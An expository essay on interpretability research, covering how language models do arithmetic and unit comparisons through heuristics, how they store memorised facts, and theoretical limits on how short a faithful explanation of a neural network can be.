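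The trigonometric network works in much the same way. At k = 14 its scores for 7 and 15 are almost equal, and only the total over all five values of k separates them clearly. It differs from Llama in how much its parts have in common. One formula with five values of k generates all the scores in the small network, while a description of Llama's arithmetic has to list thousands of neurons with their separate conditions, strengths and gaps. Some of that list may be reducible to simpler rules. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained further on arithmetic add numbers using periodic features like those of the small network. Nikankin and colleagues accept this finding but consider it only part of a more complex mechanism.

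The bag of heuristics is much smaller than a lookup table, which would need about 90,000 entries to cover addition with numbers up to 300. It is still too big for people to use. A person can read any single heuristic, but to predict whether the model will get 226 − 68 right, they would have to add up the contributions of hundreds of neurons.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Sometimes a model relies mostly on a few heuristics. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" An exact method would convert both lengths to the same unit. In base-10 logarithms, the first number is larger by log 110 − log 1.2 ≈ 1.96, but the second unit is larger by 2. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is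 slightly larger.

The models were accurate when the two quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close. An exact method with a little noise would show the same pattern, so this alone isn't evidence that the models used heuristics. The researchers therefore tested which simple formulas best predicted how strongly a model favoured one answer. These are the results for the smallest Qwen3 model on metric lengths, where "close" means that one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

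| What the formula uses | Variation explained, all questions | Variation explained, close questions |
|---|---|---|
| The true difference between the lengths | 69% | 2% |
| Each length on a common scale, in coarse steps | 71% | 3% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

On close questions, then, the model's preference depended heavily on two crude cues and hardly at all on which length was greater.

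Sasaki and colleagues also intervened inside the models by transplanting internal activity from two questions into a third. The activity that represents the difference between the numbers came from one question, and the activity for the difference between the units came from the other. The model's answer to the third question changed as predicted more reliably than when they transplanted activity for the alternatives they considered, such as each length on a common scale.

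This second result is weaker evidence for heuristics than it may seem. The researchers predicted each answer by adding the two differences exactly, which is the correct way to compare the lengths. A model that compared the numbers, compared the units, and combined the two differences exactly would pass the same test. The case for heuristics therefore rests mainly on the fitted formulas. Sasaki and colleagues warn that their analyses don't identify a unique mechanism or completely rule out other explanations, so the models may also be doing some exact computation.

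A person can remember these two cues, unlike the 3,200 arithmetic neurons. Someone who knows them can check the answer whenever the larger number comes with the smaller unit and the quantities are close. The explanation is incomplete, but it helps with the questions on which the model is least reliable.

### One task, several mechanisms

Studies like these usually assume that a model handles all examples of a task in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested that assumption in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. A *circuit* is a small set of a model's parts and connections that is enough to perform a task when researchers neutralise everything else. Its faithfulness score is 1 if it matches the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the model with everything neutralised.

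The researchers wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and its variants include sentences with three people or with letters in place of names. Another is to say what one box contains, given a list of objects in boxes. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. In only 43 of 136 pairs did both circuits work on each other's variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. In one model, the circuit found for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

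These totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplied 101 of the pairs. All nine pairs from a task about continuing repeated sequences worked in both directions, as did three of the five from addition. Success in only one direction may mean that a broad mechanism contains a narrower one. Even among the seven pairs that failed both ways, the two circuits typically shared 45% of their combined connections. The variants seem to use overlapping machinery rather than a single rule or a set of unrelated ones.

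Rai and colleagues also found that a good score can hide such differences. They mixed addition problems with box questions and ran a standard search for one circuit. The circuit it found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The search had merged two mechanisms. We therefore can't tell from the 96% that Nikankin and colleagues report for their arithmetic circuit whether the model has one way of doing arithmetic or several.

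### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Another approach is to test the model on a related task without examining its internals. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the positions of planets almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, using the rule that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived such rules from a law of gravitation that covers much more than orbits. The researchers asked whether what the model had learned was more like Kepler's rule or Newton's law.

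Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further, this time to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When the researchers gave a simple comparison method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. They conclude that the model has learned heuristics for particular tasks rather than a single law.

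The experiment is convincing evidence that the model didn't learn Newton's laws, but weaker evidence that it didn't learn some other compact rule. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Kepler's laws are short and would predict such orbits perfectly, but they don't involve force, so a model that had learned them could fail this test. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test for a rule the researcher names in advance.

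Their results on the board game Othello suggest that a model may instead keep enough information about the board for the task it was trained on and lose some of the rest. Models that had seen only lists of moves chose legal moves almost every time. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its reconstructed board were frequently the same as those on the real one.

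### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two tiny networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and gives its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second in the ordinary way to reproduce the first one's picture.

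The pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and the later layers build on it. Changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, and the result is still a skull. In the trained network, the two halves don't become symmetrical until the final layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it splits one idea into several disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because those pieces interfere with features that should be independent of them.

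Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same defect, citing GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. Asked the same about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. A model with one general method of adding would give the same total whatever the objects were. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which could mean either that it had acquired a general method or that its separate methods now covered more cases. Kumar and colleagues accept that its behaviour can't show which is true.

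### When training favours a shared rule

We can't infer much from the skull about networks that have to handle new inputs. The second network was trained on every pixel, so it didn't need to learn that faces are symmetrical. A network can't handle new cases by memory alone, which is why Marjou's spelling network failed on the script with random letters. Any network that succeeds on new inputs must have learned something that those inputs share with its training data.

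They may share only a local pattern, as in the range and digit heuristics, or a rule for the whole task. The experiments with small networks suggest that a whole rule is more likely when there are many examples and when training penalises large weights, since storing more cases takes more weight, while a rule needs the same amount however many cases it covers. Kumar and colleagues think a network trained on very many skulls might eventually learn symmetry, or might just accumulate more fragments. They leave the experiment to future work.

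None of this evidence comes from inside the strongest models of late 2026. The largest model whose internals these researchers studied was Llama3-70B, from 2024, and the newest were the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models in the study of quantities. Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their force test on three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), without access to their weights. They gave each model ten force values from an orbit of 450 points, without mentioning that the values were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems.

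The studies of arithmetic and quantities looked at answers given immediately, but newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Sasaki and colleagues point out that a reasoning model may spread a comparison over many written words, so researchers no longer know where in the text to look for it. Such a model could write "1.2 m is 120 cm" and then compare 120 with 110. Its written steps would follow a general rule, even if it produced each step with a bag of heuristics.

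## What is there to explain in a network that has memorised facts?

Subtraction follows a rule, even if a language model approximates it with thousands of heuristics, but there is no rule for getting from the name Michael Jordan to basketball. A model that gives the right sport must have stored that fact, so researchers who look inside the model for a method may find only the stored fact.

### The sports of 1,500 athletes

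In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They gave it prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

A transformer has attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which are layers of ordinary neurons that process each word separately. The researchers identified three stages by disabling parts of the model and observing how its answers changed. The first two attention layers combine the first name and surname. Five MLPs then turn the combined name into a pattern of activity that represents the sport, and later attention layers move that information to the end of the prompt.

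The lookup happens in those five MLPs, which have about 50,000 neurons. The researchers isolated the MLPs from the rest of the model and found that they still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of names, compared with about 33% for guessing. But the researchers could not explain how the neurons get from the name to the sport.

### Two explanations that failed

Google DeepMind's researchers began with the simplest mechanism they could think of. A neuron receives 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", subtracts 1, and cannot output less than zero, so it is active only when both words are present. One such neuron for each athlete would be easy to interpret but wasteful, so they supposed that each neuron serves many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron shared by Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to "Tim Jordan", but such errors would average out over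 many neurons.

The results contradicted this explanation in three ways. If it were true, the five layers would work independently, but cutting the connections between them damaged the model's answers. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about a person, but there was almost no such overlap across nine facts about Michael Jordan. Finally, the neurons that pass on the sport would respond directly to the two names. For a typical athlete, these direct responses accounted for only about 23% of the effect, so much of it must have come through earlier neurons.

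The researchers also considered that the early layers might scramble each name into an arbitrary code, which later layers match to a sport. Scrambling would be useful because Michael Jordan and Michael Smith share a first name but not necessarily a sport. If the early layers only scrambled names, nobody should be able to read the sport from them. To check, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activity after each layer for 80% of the names and tested it on the rest. It was right 50% of the time from the name alone and improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. This rules out pure scrambling but not partial scrambling, which they found extremely hard to refute.

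One neuron did seem to have a meaning. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it was more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time, and the model did worse on baseball players when the neuron was removed. But it also responded to "External" in Wikipedia's "External links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping", and part of its effect was to amplify what earlier neurons had computed.

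The team gave up after six or seven person-months. They had also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of whole numbers. They knew all the data in this case, but found these networks no easier to interpret. This makes it less likely that they failed only because a real language model is messy, though the evidence comes from a single team. The 1,500 facts about sports are also a small part of what 50,000 neurons can store, so the researchers saw only a fraction of what each neuron does.

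### The argument that only the table is left

Google DeepMind's team then asked whether there had been anything to find. Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of description. A *microfeature*, such as "is Michael Jordan", is so specific that it fits only one example or a few closely related ones. A *macrofeature*, such as "first name is George", is general enough to fit many examples.

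1. In a pure memorisation task, known examples give no help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is.
2. A macrofeature that helped to determine the answer would also help with new examples, so a pure memorisation task has none.
3. Whatever the network computes on the way to its answer must therefore be either an irrelevant macrofeature or a mixture of microfeatures.
4. An irrelevant macrofeature doesn't explain the answer, and a mixture of microfeatures has no simpler description than a list of the cases in it.
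5. The only exact account of the network's method is therefore the lookup table itself.

"Plays basketball" is also a macrofeature, but it doesn't count because it is the answer the network has to produce. Pythia carries macrofeatures that are irrelevant to the sport, such as "first name is George", through all five layers. A researcher could find one of these and describe it correctly without learning anything about how the model arrives at a sport.

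### Four names and three neurons

An invented network with three neurons illustrates a mixture of microfeatures. Each neuron adds a number to a total, and the network answers "basketball" if the total is above zero and "baseball" if it is below.

| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | +3 | −1 | 0 | +2 | Basketball |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | −1 | +3 | +2 | Basketball |
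| Babe Ruth | +2 | −3 | 0 | −1 | Baseball |
| George Brett | 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 | Baseball |

All four answers are right, but no neuron represents a sport. Neuron 1 favours basketball for both Jordan and Ruth, though Ruth played baseball. Neuron 2 favours baseball for everyone. The full description of neuron 1 is "3 × is Michael Jordan + 2 × is Babe Ruth". Each column is a small lookup table, and the network adds up the three tables to get its answers.

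The twelve numbers in the three columns only have to put two totals above zero and two below. Countless other sets of numbers would do this equally well, and nothing in training favours one that people can read.

We can describe any network in this way, even one that has learned a general rule, if we limit it to a finite list of inputs. Google DeepMind's team give the example of a neuron in an image classifier. We could list its activity for every picture, but someone who looked at the pictures with the highest activity might notice that they all have a vertical edge on the left. We could then replace the whole list with "detects a left-hand edge". We can't do this for Neuron 1, because Jordan and Ruth have nothing relevant in common.

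### Memorisation with rules of thumb

Few real tasks are pure memorisation. The sports task was supposed to come close, but the simple classifier reached 50% accuracy on names it had not seen, using only the words in them. Google DeepMind's team suggest that some surnames are distinctive and that a name's cultural origin may be a clue to the sport.

They call such tasks *memorisation with rules of thumb*. Known examples help somewhat with new ones, but getting every case right requires memorising exceptions. Their example is the English plural, where adding "s" usually works but the plural of "child" has to be learned separately. English spelling is another such task.

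Facts about a person can also help to predict one another, even when the person's name predicts none of them. Anyone who has memorised that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't need to memorise separately that he plays basketball. A network that has to store both facts can save space by using the connection, and researchers can then look inside it for a macrofeature such as "plays for a basketball team".

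For these tasks the argument covers only the exceptions, but there may be many of them. Pythia's five layers were right far more often than the classifier that used only the athletes' names. A better classifier would narrow the gap, though the team doubt that any would come near the model's accuracy without memorising the athletes.

### Orderly ways to store arbitrary facts

Google DeepMind's argument leaves open the possibility that a network uses a simple scheme to store arbitrary facts. The numbers in a telephone directory are arbitrary, but anyone can explain how the directory works, because it lists names in alphabetical order with a number beside each.

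*Computation in Superposition* describes a network small enough to check by hand. It uses six neurons to recognise the names of eight famous athletes and reject other combinations of the same first and last names. Storing more facts than a network has neurons is called *superposition*. Each neuron responds to four of the athletes, and each athlete activates a different set of three neurons. The network adds 1 for every active neuron and subtracts 2.5, so "Peyton Manning" scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and passes, while "Peyton Ruth" activates only two neurons, scores −0.5 and fails. The same scheme needs only 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

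A network trained on this task used that scheme in some of its neurons and a different one in the rest. In the other scheme, each first name has a number and the matching surname has its negative. "Babe" might be +1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" is +2 and "Manning" −2. The two numbers for a famous name add up to zero, and two neurons detect any total above or below zero. These two neurons can handle any number of athletes, provided no two athletes share a first name or a surname.

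So training can produce a storage scheme that a person can state in a sentence, even when the facts are arbitrary. But someone who understands the cancelling numbers still has to read the number for each name to know which pairs are famous. The task is also easier than Pythia's, since the network only has to recognise a name, not recall anything about the person. The scheme with six neurons is close to the one the Google DeepMind team ruled out for Pythia.

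The team accept that a network might store facts in a way people could understand. They suggest, for instance, that each neuron could be a weak, independent guess at the answer, with the errors cancelling when the guesses are added together. But they know of no efficient way to search through such possibilities, because each hypothesis they refute leaves many similar ones to test. They also doubt that knowing the scheme would help much if the intermediate steps still had no meaning.

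### Writing the weights by hand

A person who understands how networks store facts should be able to write a network's weights without training it. In 2026 two researchers made this a public challenge. Each fact is a random pairing of two input words with one of a set of labels, so the network can only memorise them. Entrants may use any procedure based on an explanation of how the network stores the facts, but not the usual training algorithm or any other general-purpose optimiser.

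The researchers' own entry assigns each label a set of neurons, which may overlap with other labels' sets. It sets the input weights so that each fact activates none of its correct label's neurons and as many of the others as possible. Each active neuron lowers the score of every label whose set includes it, so the correct label scores exactly zero and a wrong label scores below zero if any of its neurons is active.

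If the network has to get only 90% of the facts right, the fully hand-written entry stores about 9.7 times fewer facts than a trained network of the same size. A hybrid, in which the researchers wrote the input weights and trained the output weights, stores about 3.5 times fewer. In both, the number of facts stored grows with network size at nearly the same rate as in trained networks. If the network has to get every fact right, the fully hand-written entry falls further behind trained networks as size increases.

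One of the researchers has since reported that AI agents found hand-written solutions that match the capacity of trained networks and sometimes slightly exceed it. But a solution with the same capacity may still use a different method. The original entry identifies a label by which neurons are inactive, whereas trained networks seem to use patterns of active ones. The agents' next task is to find solutions whose weights and activity also resemble those of trained networks.

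An earlier attempt, *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), fell short in a similar way. It describes a simple network that learned a random table of bits and stored about 2 bits per weight. The best hand-built construction stored only 1.58 bits per weight, so the report could not fully explain how the trained network stored as much as it did.

### Building a memory from a formula

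*Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford University, gives formulas for building networks that store facts. In its first example, the table of answers is visible in the weights. Each input is an ordered pair of items, with +1 in the position of the first item and −1 in the position of the second. Suppose the answer for items 2 and 4 is 7. The network has one neuron per item, and a gate lets through only the neuron whose position holds +1, here neuron 2. That neuron's weight for position 4 is −7, and −7 × −1 = 7. With 100 items there are 9,900 ordered pairs, and the network stores the answer for each, with its sign reversed, in a separate weight.

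Language models represent words as long lists of numbers that overlap in complicated ways, so this arrangement doesn't carry over to them directly. Dugan and colleagues handle the general case by setting the gates at random. The output then depends linearly on the remaining weights, so a computer can solve for weights that give every stored input its required output. The procedure is easy to state, but each weight depends on many facts at once and no longer corresponds to an entry in the table.

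They also use a counting argument to show how small such a network could be. With three sports and 1,500 athletes there are 3¹⁵⁰⁰ possible tables, and picking out one of them takes about 2,400 bits. At 2 bits per weight, that is around 1,200 weights. A better storage scheme can approach this limit, but no scheme can beat it for every table. (Description length, the general form of this idea, also sets limits on how short an explanation can be.)

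In July 2026 the group published a simpler formula. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, build a network that compares a question with every question it has stored and returns a weighted sum of the stored answers:

output(q) = K(k₁, q) v₁ + K(k₂, q) v₂ + … + K(k_F, q) v_F

Here q is the question, the k's are the F stored questions and the v's are their answers, all in the form of lists of numbers. K measures similarity and is roughly the square of the ordinary dot product, so a similarity of 1 stays at 1 but a similarity of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01. The right answer therefore dominates the sum, and the others contribute a little interference. When the stored questions and answers are spread evenly in all directions, the right answer beats any other by at least

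1 − C√(F log F / (md))

where m is the number of neurons, d is the length of each list and C is a constant. As more facts go in, the interference grows until some answers are wrong. A transformer needs some of this margin to spare, because its attention layers pass on a slightly distorted version of the question.

These networks need 10 to 104 times fewer weights than an earlier construction to store the same number of facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues report in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* that the number of weights is within 6 to 10 times that of trained networks. They still consider it an open question how language models store facts after ordinary training.

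Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP is equivalent to a memory of this kind, given a suitable measure of similarity. This doesn't answer that question, because the proof works for almost any sufficiently varied set of examples, whether the network has memorised them or learned a rule. Like the columns of numbers for the three neurons, this description is nearly always available, so we can't use it to show that a particular network is a list.

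### What a person can do with the storage scheme

When a network is built from a formula, people can use their knowledge of the scheme to correct its facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, replaced a transformer's whole MLP with one that held new facts, and the transformer gave the new answers without retraining. In the 2026 version, this worked almost perfectly, while the best earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when changing a tenth of the facts. The scores also count damage to facts that should not have changed.

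Both are small demonstrations in which the researchers knew everything the MLP was supposed to contain. Nobody has a complete list of the facts to put back in an ordinary language model. Nanda has pointed out that ROME, a well-known method for editing such models, doesn't remove the old fact but adds a stronger one that overrides it. A user could not tell from the answers alone whether the old fact had been removed or overridden.

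The scheme also helps to predict errors. Garcia and colleagues show that interference increases when stored questions resemble one another, so an overfull memory is more likely to produce errors on facts about similar items. An engineer could use this to decide how large to make a network or which facts to test.

The scheme is little help with any particular fact, though. Someone who wants to know which sport the model has stored for an athlete can ask the model, which is much quicker than working through the weights and just as informative. Neither method shows whether the stored sport is correct. To contest it, a person would need a record of the athlete's career, or perhaps the training text behind the answer, which some researchers try to trace.

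Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the lookup unexplained and studying its output. After the five layers that do the lookup in Pythia, a simple classifier can read off the athlete's sport, and researchers can follow how later parts of the model use it. In a model that reasons about many facts, this could show which facts the model relied on, so that a person could check them. But the team acknowledge that without understanding the lookup, it may be hard to verify that one has found every fact it supplies.

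## How short can a true explanation be?

Storing the sports of 1,500 athletes takes about 2,400 bits if they follow no pattern. That minimum applies to explanations as well as networks, because an explanation that lets a reader work out all 1,500 answers is itself a description of the table. If the sports do follow a pattern, the minimum can be much smaller, and mathematicians have a precise definition of it.

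### The shortest program

The *description length* of something is the number of bits needed to write it down exactly in a fixed language. The small network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113 has 12,769 possible inputs. A list of its answers takes about 87,000 bits, but a line of code produces the same answers. *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest possible description. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines a model's Kolmogorov complexity as the length of the shortest program that gives the model's output for every input.

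The choice of programming language changes the measured length by no more than the length of a translator, because anyone can run a program in a second language by putting a translator in front of it. That difference matters for a small table but hardly matters for one with billions of entries.

Most tables have no short description, and the proof only requires counting. Take tables with n yes-or-no entries, which need one bit each. There are 2ⁿ of them. To save more than k bits, a table needs a description shorter than n − k bits, and the number of strings that short is

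1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1

Each description can stand for only one table, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ tables, or fewer than one in 2ᵏ, have a description that saves more than k bits. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that nobody can explain in a way that is both accurate and understandable. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision. Yampolskiy treats this as lossless compression, and no method can losslessly compress everything, because there are fewer short descriptions than long ones.

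But training doesn't pick tables at random. Only a tiny fraction of the possible tables for those 12,769 inputs can be written as a line of code, and the addition network learned one of them. Any network that succeeds on new inputs has found some pattern, so its table is unusual too. We can't work out by counting how much shorter its best description is than the table.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every table. Suppose one could, and it was 10,000 bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all tables in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. But that longer program would itself be a description of the table, only a little over 10,000 bits long, so the table's complexity could not be above a million bits. There is therefore no general procedure for proving that a table has no short explanation.

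### The cost of exceptions

Suppose a table has a million yes-or-no entries and a short rule gets 90% of them right. Anyone who wants the whole table also needs to know which 100,000 entries break the rule. Giving the position of each one takes 20 bits, so the list of exceptions would be two million bits long, twice the length of the table. A better method is to number every possible set of 100,000 exceptions and give the number of the right set. For N entries of which a share p are exceptions, this takes about N × H(p) bits, where

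H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Entries the rule gets right | Exceptions | Bits to specify them | Bits per exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 469,000 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 81,000 | 8.1 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 11,400 | 11.4 |

When a rule is right nine times out of ten, specifying the exceptions still takes almost half as many bits as the table. Each exception also takes more bits to specify as exceptions become rarer, because there are more ordinary entries to distinguish it from.

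Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, compare these lengths with what a person can memorise or read. The record for memorising π is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. The exceptions to the 99% rule contain as much information as about 24,000 digits, which a champion could memorise, while the exceptions to the 90% rule contain as much as 141,000 digits, twice the record. Someone who read ordinary prose day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, it would take four years to read a language model with a billion 16-bit weights, which is small by current standards.

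All this assumes that the exceptions have no pattern. If some do, as misspelled compounds like "plaground" do, a second rule can cover them. That rule is worth adding if it is shorter than the list it replaces. A rule that raised accuracy from 90% to 99% would save 388,000 bits. When the remaining exceptions have no pattern, the explainer has to choose between a short account that is sometimes wrong and a correct one that is too long to use.

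Rao proves that any explanation appreciably simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, and one wrong answer in a million may not matter, so it is more useful to know how many errors an explanation of a given length must make. For a million one-bit entries with no pattern, a description that is 90% accurate still takes about 531,000 bits, which is the full million minus the bits needed to specify the exceptions. A description that is 75% accurate takes about 189,000.

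Rao makes the stronger claim that, for nearly every random table, any explanation noticeably shorter than the table gets at least 25% of the entries wrong. This can't be right, because an explanation that listed 600,000 of the million entries and answered "yes" to the rest would get only about 20% wrong. Rao's proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

Suzuki and Wang include the model's performance in the trade-off. Apart from a constant and a small correction, they prove that

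−log₂ Q(y|x) + L ≥ C(y|x)

Here x is a question, y is the right answer, and Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives it. L is the length in bits of a complete explanation of how the model responds to x, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. A reader can use the explanation to work out the probability of every possible answer. Picking out the right one then takes one more bit if its probability is a half, and ten if it is about one in a thousand. The explanation and these extra bits together describe the answer, so their total length can't be less than C(y|x).

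Suzuki and Wang conclude that if a model performs well on a complex task, an explanation of it can't be both short and completely faithful. They would give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

For a single question, though, the inequality sets a low minimum for the explanation's length. A program can always print the answer, so C(y|x) is never much more than the length of the answer. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, and a page of text requires an explanation no longer than a page. The minimum is higher if we treat all million questions as one. When the answers have no pattern, a model that is certain and always right needs an explanation of a million bits. A model that gives one answer a probability of 90% each time, and is right 90% of the time, needs 531,000 bits, the same figure as before.

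### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that many real tasks have too many exceptions for a compact explanation. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go, by contrast, appears to need so many rules that nobody knows the number. Any small set of rules leaves out a lot that would improve play, so there is no good place to stop adding more. People have long tried to condense Go into instruction books, largely without success.

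Lillicrap and Kording's other example is what adults know about balloons. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. Nobody could derive these facts from a general principle. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and know many such things about each. A model that matches people's knowledge has to store this information somewhere, and Lillicrap and Kording see little hope of compressing it.

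They argue that a learned solution can't be summarised the way physicists summarise a gas. Temperature and pressure can describe a vast number of atoms because the atoms are interchangeable. Brain cells may each be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. Facts aren't interchangeable either, so averaging what someone knows about balloons and trumpets would be useless.

The argument is stronger for balloons than for Go. Writers of Go books have failed to find a compact set of rules, which is some evidence that none exists, but not proof. Lillicrap and Kording accept that researchers may one day find a language in which trained networks have compact descriptions. Their test of such a language is whether people could use it to write a powerful network without training. The hand-written networks that store random facts pass this test on a very small scale.

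Lillicrap and Kording recommend trying to understand how a network comes about. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and the equations behind it are few enough for students to learn. Someone who knows the code and equations can build variants and apply them to new tasks, which is hard to do with only a finished set of weights. But the training data are still too large to take in. Lillicrap and Kording point out that someone could hear every image and label read aloud and still not grasp the whole.

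This kind of understanding doesn't answer most of the questions a user would ask. The same code can produce a network that recognises dogs or one that recognises handwriting, so the code can't explain why a network classified a particular picture as a dog. It also doesn't show which inputs the network will get wrong, or whether the network has learned a rule or a collection of cases. An engineer could train a network and run experiments on it, but would have no more of an explanation than before.

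### Short programs that take too long

Go has a short exact description in Kolmogorov's sense, since a program for complete search would fit on a few pages. But as Lillicrap and Kording put it, there is no known compact way to value a position *instantaneously*. By contrast, no amount of computing would produce the facts about balloons from a few pages of code.

The program that builds a chess tablebase is also short. But a person following it by hand for queen against rook, at one position per second, would need 22 days to go through the 1.9 million positions once, and the program goes through them repeatedly. Whether a person can use an explanation therefore depends on how much computation it requires as well as on its length.

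| Solution | Shortest known description | Work to get one answer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a number is even | One line | Look at the last digit |
| Telephone directory | The directory | Look up one entry |
| Queen against rook, perfect play | A short program | Build the table or search to the end |
| Large language model | Billions of weights | Billions of multiplications |

Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, proposes a measure for the kind of object that takes a long time to produce from a short description. Its *logical depth* is the plausible number of steps in the computation that produced it. Imagine a computer that runs programs typed at random. P(x) is the probability that it ever outputs x, and Pₜ(x) is the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t steps deep, with b bits of confidence, if

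Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

For b = 10, this means that the ways to produce x within t steps account for less than a thousandth of the total probability of producing x.

A string of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A string of coin tosses is also shallow, although its Kolmogorov complexity is as high as possible, because the best program contains the string and prints it. The second million digits of π look random, but a short, slow program can compute them. Bennett wrote that they may be deep but that nobody had proved it, because a short, fast program might also exist. The same caution applies to tablebases, because Peter Leko's overnight success with queen against rook suggests that a person can find good moves in that endgame with far less work than building the table takes.

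For explanations, the relevant length is that of the shortest description a person could use in the time available. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related distinction, dividing the information in data into *epiplexity*, the structure an observer with limited computation can detect, and time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer. The division changes with the observer. A computer that can build the table can derive every move of the 549-move win from the rules of chess, while Krabbé could see no pattern in most of them.

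However, computer steps are only a rough guide to human effort. People recognise a face at once but need minutes to multiply two long numbers, although the first task was much harder for computers than the second. A measure of the length of an explanation for human use would have to count the steps that people find easy, and nobody has a complete list of those.

### Finding an explanation that exists

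A short, quick explanation may exist without anyone being able to find it. A computer could in principle try every program up to a given length and running time, but there are about 10³⁰ programs of just 100 bits.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, study a more specific search, for the smallest circuit in a network that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. Testing any one circuit is easy, because a computer only has to run it. But a network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible circuits, and they prove that finding the smallest one that matches the network's output is *NP-hard*. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no method can do this for every network in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

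One of their proofs turns another hard problem into a network. Suppose a host wants to find five guests at a party who all know one another. The network has a neuron for every guest, a neuron for every pair who know each other, and two extra neurons. It has a working circuit of 17 neurons (five guests, ten pairs and the two extra) exactly when five such guests exist. A quick way to find the smallest circuit would therefore also solve the party problem quickly. Settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help, because no quick method can guarantee one within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum.

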